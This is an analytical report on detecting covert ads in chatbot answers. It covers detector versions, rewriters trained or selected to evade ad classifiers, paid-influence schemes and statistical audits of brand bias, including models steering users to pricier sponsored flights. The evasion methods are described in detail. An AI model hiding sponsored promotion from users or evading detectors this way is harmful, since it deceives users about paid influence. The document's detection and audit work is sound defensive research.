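A commercial system might work advertising into an answer as it generates it, instead of inserting ads afterwards. *AdSteer* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) raises the probability of a sponsor's keywords while the model is writing. Heineking and colleagues leave advertiser-biased generation to future work. They expect token classifiers to have an advantage there because the promotion may be spread through the answer, but their experiment doesn't test this.

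No other team appears to have repeated the experiment by early December 2026. A replication should use the December 2025 release of the dataset, as Heineking and colleagues did, because with a later version a small difference in recall could come from the data instead of the detector.

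## Rewriting against a known detector, and retraining in reply

An advertiser who can run a detector can write several versions of an ad, score each one and publish the version with the lowest score. For Touché's 2025 competition, Kim and colleagues built both a detector and rewriters that used its scores to hide ads.

### Six versions of one detector

All six versions are DeBERTa classifiers, and they differ mainly in their training data. The first, V0.0, was trained only on the 2024 dataset. To test it, Kim and colleagues gave the language model Qwen2.5-7B a query, an ad-free answer and a product with its selling points, and asked it for an implicit ad that would be hard for current detectors to spot. V0.0 flagged only about 35% of the results.

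Five language models wrote the ads added for V0.1 and V0.2, inventing a product to suit each answer. The V0.1 ads all came from one prompt, while the V0.2 ads came from twelve that asked for different strategies, such as hard sell and soft sell.

The later versions also learned from deliberately difficult examples. Kim and colleagues collected real products from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write two kinds of text about them. The hard positives are subtle ads, paragraphs that promote the product without a call to action, sometimes as a made-up personal experience. The hard negatives are neutral product information that resembles an ad. Both name the product, so a detector can't tell them apart by the name.

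V0.3 learned from all of this data. V0.4 used curriculum learning, which orders the examples by difficulty, here measured by V0.1's scores. V0.5 did the same but repeated the Wikipedia examples to balance them against the ads for invented products.

The table gives the percentage of ads that each version flagged. The temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, was 1.0.

| How the ad was written | V0.0 | V0.1 | V0.2 | V0.3 | V0.4 | V0.5 |
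|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single draft, no feedback | 34.9 | 86.8 | 74.0 | 85.3 | 91.9 | 69.4 |
| Least detectable of ten drafts | 32.2 | 54.4 | 41.9 | 52.3 | 49.8 | 46.9 |
| Fine-tuned rewriter | 18.9 | 66.2 | 51.7 | 61.3 | 61.9 | 49.8 |

Kim and colleagues call these figures accuracy, but they are recall, because the detectors were tested on the rewriters' output, which is supposed to contain an ad every time. A program that flagged every answer would score 100%, so the table can't show whether V0.4 became better at recognising ads or just more likely to flag any answer. On the competition's test set, which included organic answers, V0.4 had a precision of 0.945, which suggests that it didn't flag indiscriminately. But its recall there was only 0.479, far below the 92% in the table. One likely reason is that Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote the ads used for the table, had also written some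 of V0.4's training ads.

Most of the improvement came before the difficult examples. V0.1 caught 86.8% of the single drafts, and V0.3, with the Wikipedia data added, caught slightly fewer. Ordering the examples by difficulty then raised the share by 6.5 percentage points. The Wikipedia texts may have helped so little because they are separate paragraphs about a product rather than answers with an ad inside. Each version has only one reported result, so chance differences between training runs could also explain some of the gaps, including the surprisingly weak result for V0.2's more varied ads.

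### Picking one draft out of ten

The simpler of the two attacks is best-of-N sampling. Qwen2.5-7B writes ten drafts, V0.4 scores them, and the rewriter keeps the lowest-scoring one. V0.4 flagged 49.8% of the ads chosen this way, compared with 91.9% of single drafts.

Luck accounts for most of the drop. V0.4 catches the chosen draft only if it would have caught all ten. If it catches each draft with a probability of 0.92, and the drafts are independent, the probability of catching all ten is:

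0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.43

The measured share was 50%, a little higher than independent drafts would have given, so the drafts must be partly alike. Ten of them helped the rewriter about as much as eight independent ones would have. At a temperature of 0.5, where the model varies its wording less, V0.4 caught 89.0% of single drafts and 47.7% of the chosen ones. With ten independent drafts to choose from, the second figure would have been 31%, so these ten helped only about as much as six independent ones.

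Some ads may be hard to hide however often the model rewrites them. Suppose that V0.4 always catches the ads for 30% of the products and catches each draft for the others with a probability of 0.88. It would then catch about 92% of single drafts and 50% of the best of ten, close to the real results. With fifty drafts, it would still catch 30%. If each draft instead had an independent 92% chance of being caught, V0.4 would catch less than 2% of the best of fifty. Kim and colleagues tested only ten drafts, so we can't tell from their results how many more ads an advertiser could hide by generating more.

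### Training a rewriter on low-scoring drafts

Best-of-N sampling needs ten drafts and ten scores for every ad. To avoid this cost, Kim and colleagues also trained a rewriter to produce ads that are hard to detect at the first attempt. For each training example, they generated five drafts and selected the one with the lowest score from V0.4, which we can call y*. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to make that draft more probable by minimising this loss:

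loss = −log P(y* | query, answer and product)

Once trained, the rewriter works without the detector. At a temperature of 0.5, the V0.4 detector caught 46.2% of its ads, slightly fewer than with best-of-N sampling (choosing from ten drafts) at the same setting. At 1.0, V0.4 caught 61.9%, and the method looks weaker than best-of-N sampling. Kim and colleagues suggest that a lower temperature makes the text more coherent, so the ad fits in better.

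The two methods also affected V0.0 differently. Choosing from ten drafts using V0.4's scores lowered the share of ads that V0.0 caught only from 34.9% to 32.2%, while the fine-tuned rewriter lowered it to 18.9%. Selection probably exploited weaknesses specific to V0.4 and versions trained on similar data, whereas fine-tuning seems to have changed the style of the ads more generally. Kim and colleagues caution that an ad that evades a classifier may still be obvious to a person.

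### A rewriter trained without an ad detector

The hardest ads to detect in the competition came from Dutta and colleagues, who didn't use a trained ad detector. They had Mistral 7B write several answers to each query, all promoting the same product. A second copy of Mistral 7B then scored how noticeable the promotion was, from 0 to 1. This copy was given the product and its selling points, so its task was to rate how well an answer hid a known ad, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

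For each query, the most covert and the most overt answer formed a pair, with the covert one marked as preferred. Dutta and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on these pairs with a method called Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO). They describe the loss as a sum of two parts:

loss = L_LM + 0.5 × L_rank

The first part is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly, which keeps the writing fluent. The second part penalizes the model unless it favours the covert answer over the overt one by a set margin. Training took 30 steps with eight pairs each, or at most 240 pairs.

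Kiesel and colleagues scored all the teams' ads with a ModernBERT detector that the teams couldn't consult. The evasion score is the share of ads it missed. The third column gives the approximate number of false alarms on about 100 ad-free answers from the same system, calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Who generated the answers | Evasion score | Ad-free answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
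| Dutta and colleagues, second version | 0.279 | 0 |
| Dutta and colleagues, first version | 0.170 | 1 |
| Kim and colleagues, best of ten | 0.142 | 50 |
| Kamani and colleagues, Qwen2.5 | 0.090 | 10 |
| Kamani and colleagues, Qwen3 | 0.082 | 4 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.004 | 68 |

A chart in Dutta and colleagues' paper gives reason to doubt their claim that preference training earned them the top score. Mistral 7B without this training had an evasion score of 0.27, and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B had 0.29. Judging by the published recall figures, each submission had roughly 265 ads, so the 95% confidence interval for the winning score runs from about 0.23 to 0.33. Both other scores fall within that range, so the results don't distinguish the three models.

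Dutta and colleagues warn that the untrained models' scores may be too high because the models sometimes left out the promotion by accident. The trained model could have done the same, so showing that the training helped would require checking how well each system's answers promoted the product.

The evasion score also makes the ads by Kim and colleagues look easier to detect than they were. ModernBERT flagged about half of the ad-free answers from the same system, so a flag was weak evidence that an answer contained an ad.

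The many false alarms may come partly from the prompt used to generate the ad-free answers. Kim and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B to write them in a style that would make it easy to add ads later. A chatbot operator could do the same and make all its answers sound slightly promotional, so that the paid parts stand out less. An outside advertiser who supplies only the ad could not do this.

### Whether the evasion carries over to other detectors

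In a cross-evaluation, Kiesel and colleagues ran every team's detector on every team's generated answers. Kim and colleagues' rewriter had used V0.4 to select its ads. The table compares recall on those ads with the average recall on ads from the other two teams' four systems.

| Detector | Recall on ads selected with V0.4 | Average recall on the other teams' ads |
|---|---|---|
| V0.4 | 0.225 | 0.660 |
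| ModernBERT, the organisers' hidden detector | 0.858 | 0.845 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base with the user's query | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| MiniLM baseline | 0.311 | 0.209 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.120 | 0.384 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.082 | 0.432 |

V0.4 missed more than three quarters of the ads selected to evade it but only a third of the others. ModernBERT, the smaller DeBERTa and MiniLM did about as well on the selected ads as on the rest, or better.

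DeBERTa-v3-large and RoBERTa-large had much lower recall on the selected ads, possibly because of the ads' general style rather than because the evasion carried over to them. Both had been trained only on the 2024 data, like V0.0, which missed most of this rewriter's ads even without selection. To find out whether the evasion carried over, the organisers would have needed to run the same detectors on the drafts that the rewriter rejected.

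It is also odd that V0.4 caught only 22.5% of the selected ads here, after catching 49.8% in the team's own test. A modest change in the queries or products could explain the difference, because best-of-N sampling magnifies small weaknesses. With ten independent drafts, V0.4 would catch only 22% of the selected ads even if its recall on single drafts were 0.86.

Kamani and colleagues also used their own detector as a filter, but it had no comparable effect. Their system wrote up to three versions of an ad and chose one based on how natural it seemed and how much of the original wording it kept. If their RoBERTa-large detector flagged the result, the system tried again, up to ten times. RoBERTa-large still caught 74% of the final ads written with Qwen3 and 51% of those written with Qwen2.5. It caught an average of 18.6% of the other teams' ads.

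A likely explanation is that the attempts were too similar. The system inserted a transition sentence naming the product and its qualities, as in the paper's example, "For instance, TD Beyond Checking and Savings Accounts offers tiered interest, relationship benefits". Rewording such a sentence may not change its score much. The paper describes the check only for ads that had passed the thresholds for naturalness and overlap, so some ads may also have skipped it.

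A detector's recall can differ between a team's own ads and other ads even without feedback. Dutta and colleagues didn't use their query-aware DeBERTa to generate anything, yet its recall was 0.669 on their own ads and 0.739 on the rest. The gap for V0.4 is about six times as large, so selection is a much more convincing explanation there.

### Retraining on the ads that got through

A defender's obvious reply is to collect the ads that evaded the detector, label them and retrain it. The improvement from V0.0 to V0.4 shows that a detector can learn to recognise subtler ads, but that training came before the attacks. Kim and colleagues describe their work as "adversarial co-evolution", yet their account of the six versions doesn't include a new detector trained on the selected or fine-tuned ads. Kiesel and colleagues write that the detector also learned from the rewriter's output. Even if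 it did, Kim and colleagues report no second attack on the improved detector.

Kamani and colleagues propose retraining on their own generated ads as future work. No study published by early December 2026 appears to have run several rounds of attack and retraining with generated ads.

The nearest equivalent, *RADAR* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), deals with fake news. In each of five rounds, a language model rewrote 500 real news articles with false details, and a detector then trained on these and 500 other real articles. After each round, the language model received the words that most influenced the detector, an explanation of how the detector had recognised the fake, and suggestions for a better one. In one example, the original report said the cause of an explosion was unknown, while the fake blamed a faulty gas line and cited a city inspector. The feedback was to keep the uncertainty.

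The detector generally improved over the rounds and also got better at recognising fakes from a generator it hadn't trained against. That is a good sign for retraining, but the setup favoured the detector, which trained on 1,000 articles per round. The generator adapted mostly through its prompt and had a single training step on one successful fake. An advertiser with money at stake could train its generator much more.

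The detector in *RADAR* could also retrieve other news reports and compare them with the article's claims. This would help detect ads that invent product features, but not ads that are accurate in every detail, because the payment makes them ads.

Retraining on evasive ads also risks more false alarms. Subtler ads look more like ordinary product information, so a detector trained on them could learn to flag any mention of a brand. To help prevent this, a developer should add new hard negatives (neutral examples that resemble ads) along with the new ads, and check precision after every round of retraining.

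### Keeping the detector private

An advertiser can't select drafts against a detector they can't run. The competition results suggest that keeping a detector hidden helps. V0.4 missed 78% of the ads selected with its own scores, while the hidden ModernBERT missed 14%. Similarly, when Kamani and colleagues tested 169 of their responses with the organisers' public MiniLM detector, its recall was only 0.222, but ModernBERT later caught more than 90% of their ads.

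A regulator could keep its detector on its own server, but an ad blocker that runs in the browser is available to everyone, including advertisers. Hiding its scores wouldn't help much, because the advertiser can keep generating drafts until the blocker lets one through.

Keeping a detector private protects it only partly if its developer used public data, because an advertiser could train a substitute on the same datasets and use it to select drafts. Selecting drafts with V0.4 also reduced the share that V0.1 and V0.3 caught by more than 30 percentage points, and these versions shared much of their training data. ModernBERT probably benefited from being trained on the 2025 data, which the teams hadn't used.

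Paraphrasing can help text evade a detector even if the attacker never consults it. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested this on detectors that distinguish machine-written from human text, using another model to paraphrase machine-written passages. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, one OpenAI detector caught 100% of the machine-written passages before paraphrasing and 60% after. Paraphrasing may work less well against ad detectors, since a reworded ad still has to recommend the product.

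### Combining detectors that miss different ads

A defender can also run two detectors and flag an answer if either one does. An ad then gets through only if both miss it, so the benefit depends on how much their misses overlap. In the style experiment by Heineking and colleagues, an average of 45% of the ads that MiniLM or MPNet missed got past both (a Jaccard index of 0.452).

On the covert-rational ads from newer models, MiniLM missed 710 of 1,904 and MPNet missed 777. If their overlap on this set matched the average, both would have missed about 463 ads:

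0.452 × (710 + 777) / 1.452 ≈ 463

Together, MiniLM and MPNet would have caught about 76% of the ads, compared with 63% for MiniLM alone and 59% for MPNet alone. They would have wrongly flagged at most 58 of the 4,316 organic answers. But the ModernBERT token classifier missed only 21 of these ads by itself, so replacing a weak detector can help much more than adding another weak one.

Overlap matters even more when the advertiser can choose among drafts. Suppose two detectors each miss 8% of drafts and the advertiser writes ten independent drafts. If only one detector is in use, at least one draft gets through 57% of the time. The table shows how often this happens when both are in use.

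| Overlap between the two detectors' misses | Share of drafts that both miss | Chance that at least one of ten gets through |
|---|---|---|
| They miss exactly the same drafts | 8% | 57% |
| Jaccard index of 0.452 | 5% | 40% |
| Their misses are independent | 0.64% | 6% |

An advertiser would have a good chance of evading two detectors with similar weaknesses. If the weaknesses were unrelated, an attack with ten drafts would rarely succeed, but with a hundred drafts the chance in the last row would rise to 47%. The defender would need to choose detectors that work differently and limit how many drafts an advertiser can test.

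Even a more varied pair of detectors, such as a token classifier and a sentence-pair classifier, would remain open to attack, because an advertiser who could run both could look for ads that both miss.

### A theoretical limit for every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit on detection that is relevant to whether advertisers could eventually make ads undetectable by improving them. They had human and machine-written text in mind, but the limit applies to any two kinds of text, including answers with ads and organic answers.

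The limit concerns the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots a detector's recall against its false-alarm rate at every threshold. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen answer with an ad scores higher than a randomly chosen organic one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

The other quantity is the total variation distance (TV), which measures how different the two kinds of text are. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines it as the largest difference in probability that the two can have for any event. For ad detection, an event can be any rule for flagging answers. TV is then the largest possible gap between the share of answers with ads that a rule flags and the share of organic answers it flags. It is 0 if the two kinds of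 text are statistically identical and 1 if a rule can separate them perfectly. The best possible detector obeys this limit:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The formula follows from the definition of TV. At a false-alarm rate of x, recall can't exceed x + TV, and it can't exceed 1 either. The highest possible curve therefore starts at TV, rises in a straight line until it reaches 1 at x = 1 − TV, and stays there. The area under that curve is the right-hand side of the formula.

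Suppose that TV is 0.2. The highest possible AUROC is:

0.5 + 0.2 − 0.2²/2 = 0.68

A detector that flagged 1% of organic answers could then catch at most 21% of the ads. No improvement in training or architecture would raise that limit, because the text doesn't contain enough information.

Today's inserted ads are far from this limit. Any detector's recall minus its false-alarm rate estimates a lower bound on TV. On the covert-rational ads from newer models, the ModernBERT token classifier caught 98.9% of the ads and flagged about 0.2% of the organic answers, so TV was about 0.99 or more for those two sets of text. Other detectors missed 40% of the same ads because of their own shortcomings.

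For the answers by Kim and colleagues, the hidden ModernBERT caught 86% of the ads and flagged half of the ad-free answers, which gives an estimated total variation distance of only 0.36. The true distance could be much larger, because a better detector might separate the answers with ads from those without. Sadasivan and colleagues note that this distance is hard to estimate from a finite number of texts.

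The limit also applies to one text at a time. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that if the two kinds of text differ at all, the distance between collections of them approaches 1 as the collections grow. Suppose a detector flags 21% of answers with ads and 1% of answers without them. As an ad blocker, it would miss most ads, but if a chatbot put ads in every answer, the detector would flag about 21 of every 100 answers, compared with about one if there were no ads. If only a tenth of the answers had ads, it would flag about three, so an auditor would need more answers to be confident of the difference. By collecting answers, an auditor can thus find that a service probably inserts ads, but not which answers contain them. The auditor would also need to know how often the detector flags comparable answers without ads.

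Another reason to doubt that TV could fall to 0 for ads is that an ad must promote something, whereas a model that imitates human writing perfectly loses nothing by becoming undetectable. If answers with ads had exactly the same distribution as organic ones, they would mention the sponsor's product no more often and praise it no more warmly, so the advertiser would be paying for nothing.

Suppose that every answer with an ad for the Cold Brew Tea Bottle names the bottle, while only 2% of organic answers to the same queries do. A rule that flags any answer naming the bottle then has a gap of 0.98, so TV is, by definition, at least 0.98.

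This rule works only for someone who knows which product to look for. An ad blocker has to cover thousands of possible sponsors, and a rule that flags any product name would also flag most organic shopping advice. The argument is even weaker when the user asks about the sponsor by name. An organic answer to a question about UnitedHealthcare's app would mention UnitedHealthcare anyway, so an ad might add only a slightly more favorable description.

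## Paid influence that leaves no separate passage

Touché's sample answer about cold brew coffee recommends three coffee makers before the inserted ad begins. If one manufacturer had instead paid the search engine to put its coffee maker first, the answer would contain only three ordinary recommendations. The Webis datasets include many such recommendations labeled "organic", so a detector trained on them would probably find nothing.

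Payment could also determine which products the answer names. The main evidence would then be a competitor's absence, which leaves a detector no sentence to flag. If payment only made the wording more favorable, a detector might flag the praise, but unpaid answers to shopping questions praise products too.

In one condition of the experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, the chatbot showed sponsored books first in a row of recommendations but kept their original, neutral descriptions. Only the order favoured the sponsor, so a text detector would have had no promotional wording to detect.

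### Bidding on each word

Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, proposed an auction in which advertisers bid for influence over every token. Each advertiser has a language model, which can simply be a shared model with that advertiser's prompt. At each step, these models read the text so far and compute probabilities for the next token. The auction averages the probabilities, weighted by the bids:

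q(t) = Σ bᵢ pᵢ(t) / Σ bᵢ

Here bᵢ is advertiser i's bid, and pᵢ(t) is the probability its model gives token t. A program draws a token from q, adds it to the text and repeats.

Suppose Alpha Airlines bids 3 and Beta Resort bids 1. The airline's model gives the word "Alpha" a probability of 0.8, and the resort's model gives it 0.2. The combined probability is (3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) / 4 = 0.65. With equal bids, it would be 0.5.

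Dütting and colleagues tried this with a modified version of Google's Bard. When the airline's share of the total bids was between 75% and 40%, the model wrote joint ads for the flight and the resort. At 25%, it mentioned only the resort. With two competing hotels, the model usually named only one, but when the bids were nearly equal it sometimes named hotels that didn't exist, such as "Gamma Resort" instead of Gamma Hotel.

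The auction is designed for space already set aside for commercial content, so all the models in it write ads. To influence ordinary answers, a chatbot operator could add the chatbot's usual model to the average and give it most of the weight. Advertisers would then shift the odds of some words without adding a separate passage.

Under the proposed payment rule, an advertiser pays for a token only if its bid changed which token the model produced. The operator could therefore record each token that bids changed, but a reader couldn't reconstruct that record from the finished answer.

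### Changing the odds of whole answers

Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, start from a reference model that writes useful answers without regard to advertisers. Their scheme makes an answer more likely if advertisers value it, but limits how far the answers can depart from those of the reference model. The ideal distribution is:

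π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(Σ rᵢ(x, y) / τ) / Z(x)

The reference model gives answer y to query x with probability π_ref(y | x), and rᵢ(x, y) is the value of that answer to advertiser i. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The operator sets τ, and a higher τ keeps the answers closer to the reference model's.

Suppose that the reference model has two possible answers about coffee makers, identical except for the order of two brands. Brand B's manufacturer is the only advertiser, and it assigns a value of 1 to the answer that puts its brand first. With τ = 1, the calculation is:

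| First brand | Reference probability | Advertiser's value | Weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 × e⁰ = 0.70 | 0.70 / 1.515 ≈ 0.46 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 × e¹ ≈ 0.815 | 0.815 / 1.515 ≈ 0.54 |

Brand B now comes first in 54% of answers instead of 30%. With τ = 5 the share would be 34%, and with τ = 0.5 it would be 76%.

A detector that flagged every answer in which brand B came first would catch 54% of the answers from the paid system and wrongly flag 30% of those from the unpaid one. Better training couldn't reduce these errors.

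The practical version may be easier to detect. It generates a set of candidate answers, say 20, then picks one at random, with odds based on the reference model and how much the advertisers value each answer. Soumalias and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 on 50 queries, with two advertisers for each. Candidates from the reference model alone didn't benefit the advertisers, because that model rarely named their brands. The scheme worked much better when the model also received descriptions of the advertisers and an instruction to try to mention them. When asked how to learn an instrument online, the model then recommended "MusicMastery" for lessons and "InstaTune" for learning tools. A detector trained on inserted ads might well flag such sentences.

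Both schemes are proposals, and neither paper reports that a commercial chatbot uses one. Several members of Dütting's team worked at Google Research, but that doesn't show that Google adopted the auction.

### Testing classifiers on biased answers

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have run a text classifier on answers from either scheme. The closest test is in *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026), which set up two small language models to promote Mercedes in answers about cars and Lenovo in answers about laptops. Half of the 400 answers contained promotion, which the models wrote as part of the answer. Other language models then judged each answer, given the user's question and a description of commercial manipulation.

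| Judge | Share of promotional answers flagged | Share of other answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.0% | 45.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.5% | 14.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 81.5% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.0% | 13.0% |
| o3 | 36.0% | 8.5% |

Srivastav and colleagues consider this a best case for detection, because the promotion was overt and the judges knew what kind of manipulation to look for. The judges would have much less to notice if a scheme only moved a brand up the list more often.

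These judges are no longer the strongest models, but the newer GPT-5.4 missed 18% of cases across all ten kinds of manipulation in the study, while GPT-4.1 missed 12%. Srivastav and colleagues also trained classifiers on embeddings of the questions and answers. For several kinds of manipulation, F1 fell below 0.15 when the topic changed, so a classifier trained to detect promotion of Mercedes may miss promotion of Lenovo.

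### Comparing many answers

An auditor can look for bias across many answers instead of judging each one alone. The auditor asks a fixed set of shopping questions, records whether each answer names the brand and in what position, and compares the results with answers that the payment could not have affected.

Answers for comparison could come from an ad-free version of the service. In August, ChatGPT showed ads only on its Free and Go plans, so its more expensive plans are an obvious source. However, answers could also differ between plans because the plans may use different models. If payment influenced the answers on every plan, the comparison would not reveal it.

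Suppose that the brand appears in 20% of the ad-free answers and 30% of the others. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists (5% significance). The number of answers needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7)]² / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 293

The 0.25 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance level and power. The auditor needs about 586 answers in total. For the change from 30% to 54% in the coffee-maker example, about 66 per group would be enough.

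The formula assumes that answers are independent, but repeated answers to one question tend to name the same brands. A standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten answers per question and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so each group would need about 1,084 answers, spread over about 108 questions.

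*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) gives a reason to ask more questions instead of repeating each one more times. In data on 250 different questions, one or two answers per question were enough to measure reliably how the number of brands named varied between questions, but even five answers each were too few for five versions of a single gift question. Żatuchin therefore recommends using a pilot study to choose the number of repeats. The data come from Żatuchin's own research group, whose method is part of a commercial product. A correction withdrew the first version's fixed recommendations because they were based on synthetic data.

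Asking the same questions with and without ads removes much of the variation between questions from the comparison. *TourMart* (2026), an audit tool for AI travel agents that may favour offers with higher commissions, applies an exact McNemar test to such paired answers. This test ignores pairs where both versions give the same result. Suppose an auditor asks 100 questions once with ads and once without. In 18 pairs, only the version with ads names the brand, and in 6, only the ad-free version does. If ads made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

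If no ad-free version exists, the auditor can compare answers from before and after a campaign started. Żatuchin warns that a provider can change how a model runs without changing its version number, which could shift the results. Tracking similar brands that didn't advertise helps separate the campaign's effect from such changes. If the advertiser's mention rate rose from 20% to 30% while the other brands' rate rose from 20% to 27%, only three points of the increase could be attributed to the campaign.

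### Why brands appear more often without paying

Even a reliable difference between brands doesn't prove payment. In the most detailed recent audit, *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) put 80 questions about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty in Italy to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar. They asked each question with and without web search, and either alone or after one of three descriptions of the buyer. They repeated every combination ten times, which gave them 19,200 answers.

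The answers named 1,176 brands often enough to analyse. Monaco and colleagues measured a brand's popularity by how often people in Italy searched for it on Google. In answers with web search, the most popular fifth of brands appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand, depending on the service. The researchers did not study payment, and it isn't needed to explain these figures. Popular brands probably also advertise more, so an auditor who simply compared advertisers with other companies could mistake the effect of popularity for paid influence.

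Training data are a likely cause, because popularity mattered about as much when the models couldn't search the web. A brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in 0.87 more answers per 100 without web search and 0.89 more with it.

A second experiment showed that product quality does not explain all of the preference. Four models ranked five product pages, one of which carried either its real brand and product names or invented ones. The page ranked 0.44 places higher on average with the real names, although the description was otherwise identical. Rewriting the page in a more fluent or authoritative style, without changing the facts, moved it by only about 0.02 places.

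Search results also affect which brands a chatbot names. When two answers to the same question came from more similar web searches, they named more similar brands. An advertising campaign that led to more reviews and news coverage could therefore raise a brand's mention rate without any payment to the chatbot's operator. A better product launched during the campaign could also raise that rate.

In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek more than 2,000 questions on ten topics and found that Gemini and GPT markedly favoured American brands and destinations.

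The Italian audit also suggests that 293 answers per group will often be too few. Even brands in the most popular fifth appeared in only 1.2% to 5.3% of answers on average, because most questions didn't concern their products. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% would take about 3,800 answers per group. An auditor can reduce that number by asking only questions to which the brand is a plausible answer.

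### Audits with a known sponsor

Researchers can study the effect of sponsorship more directly by writing it into the model's instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* reports 100 trials on each of twelve models. Each model acted as a booking assistant for a site with sponsoring airlines and had to choose between a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 and a comparable one for $500 to $700. The ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o averaged 53%.

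When the user asked for a neutral comparison table first, the averages fell to 1% and 0%. The models could evidently identify the better offer, so a preference for the expensive flight itself probably doesn't explain the earlier choices. But asking for a table changes the task, so the most direct control would be the original question without the sponsorship instruction.

The audit also shows how easily automatic scoring can go wrong. In an early version, the model that classified the answers ran out of tokens before producing a classification. The program recorded those trials as "unclear", so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was only 4.7%. An auditor should check a sample of the recorded results against the answers.

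Outside auditors can't edit a commercial chatbot's hidden instructions, but an advertiser could help them run a similar experiment. The advertiser would run its chatbot campaign only in randomly chosen weeks and keep its other marketing unchanged, while the auditors asked the chatbot the same questions every week. If the chatbot reliably mentioned the brand more often in weeks when the campaign ran, the brand's popularity, its product quality and the chatbot's training data could not easily explain the difference. The result would apply only to that advertiser's campaign.

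## Testing a detector and reporting the result

Audits of many answers can reveal that payment influences a chatbot, but an ad blocker has to judge the one answer on the screen. To find out how well a detector does this, a developer should start with the tests that take the least time and money, because a detector that fails them isn't ready for the others.

### Trivial programs as a baseline

A program that flags every answer has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the base rate, the share of answers that contain an ad. In the competition's test set, the base rate is 2,055 / 6,748 ≈ 0.305, so flagging every answer gives an F1 of 0.467. One of the submitted MPNet detectors got this score by doing exactly that. Unless the score for flagging everything is reported alongside it, 0.467 looks like the result of a mediocre detector.

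Flagging at random is another useful comparison. Kiesel and colleagues list two versions of DeBERTa-v3-large from the same team. The first flagged about 35% of the answers and had an F1 of 0.332, barely better than the score of about 0.32 expected from flagging 35% at random. The second reached 0.639, which suggests that the first had a technical fault.

A detector that flags every answer gets a higher F1 score when more of the answers contain ads, so F1 scores from test sets with different proportions of ads aren't comparable. Kiesel and colleagues ran the detectors on answers that the teams had generated, about 73% of which contained ads. The MPNet detector that flagged everything averaged an F1 of 0.842 on other teams' answers, while the query-aware DeBERTa that had won the competition scored 0.822.

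Developers can also train a classifier only on information that shouldn't reveal the label, such as the answer's length, its topic and the name of the search engine. Length probably does reveal it, because an inserted ad makes an answer longer. In the cold brew example, the ad accounts for about a quarter of the text. If such a classifier clearly scores better than flagging every answer, a detector could get part of its score the same way, and the developer should balance the test set before going on.

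### Precision when ads are rare

About 31% of the answers in the 2025 reference set contain ads. Nobody knows what share of commercial chatbots' answers contain unlabelled ads, but it could be far lower, and precision falls as ads become rarer. Recall and the false-alarm rate (the share of organic answers that the detector flags) don't depend on how common ads are, so a developer can use them to calculate precision for any share of answers with ads.

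Heineking and colleagues report precision and recall, from which the false-alarm rate follows. MiniLM found 1,785 of the 1,904 ads with a precision of 0.976:

false alarms = 1,785 × (1 / 0.976 − 1) ≈ 44

false-alarm rate = 44 / 4,316 ≈ 1.0%

The same calculation gives about 0.2% for the ModernBERT token classifier and 5.3% for the random forest. Now suppose that 1% of answers contain an ad. Of 10,000 answers, 100 have ads and 9,900 don't:

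| Detector | Ads found | Organic answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, tokens | 0.998 × 100 ≈ 100 | 0.0022 × 9,900 ≈ 22 | 100 / 122 ≈ 0.82 |
| MiniLM, sentence pairs | 0.938 × 100 ≈ 94 | 0.0102 × 9,900 ≈ 101 | 94 / 195 ≈ 0.48 |
| Random forest | 0.914 × 100 ≈ 91 | 0.0534 × 9,900 ≈ 529 | 91 / 620 ≈ 0.15 |

On the reference set, the forest's precision of 0.883 looks respectable. At a base rate of 1%, more than five in six of its flags would be wrong. In general, with base rate b, recall R and false-alarm rate F:

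precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

Since the true base rate is unknown, a developer should report several:

| Base rate | ModernBERT, tokens | MiniLM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| 1% | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

For a user who reads 20 answers a day, the forest would raise about one false alarm a day, MiniLM one every five days, and ModernBERT about one every three weeks. If 1% of answers contained an ad, the same user would see a real ad about every five days.

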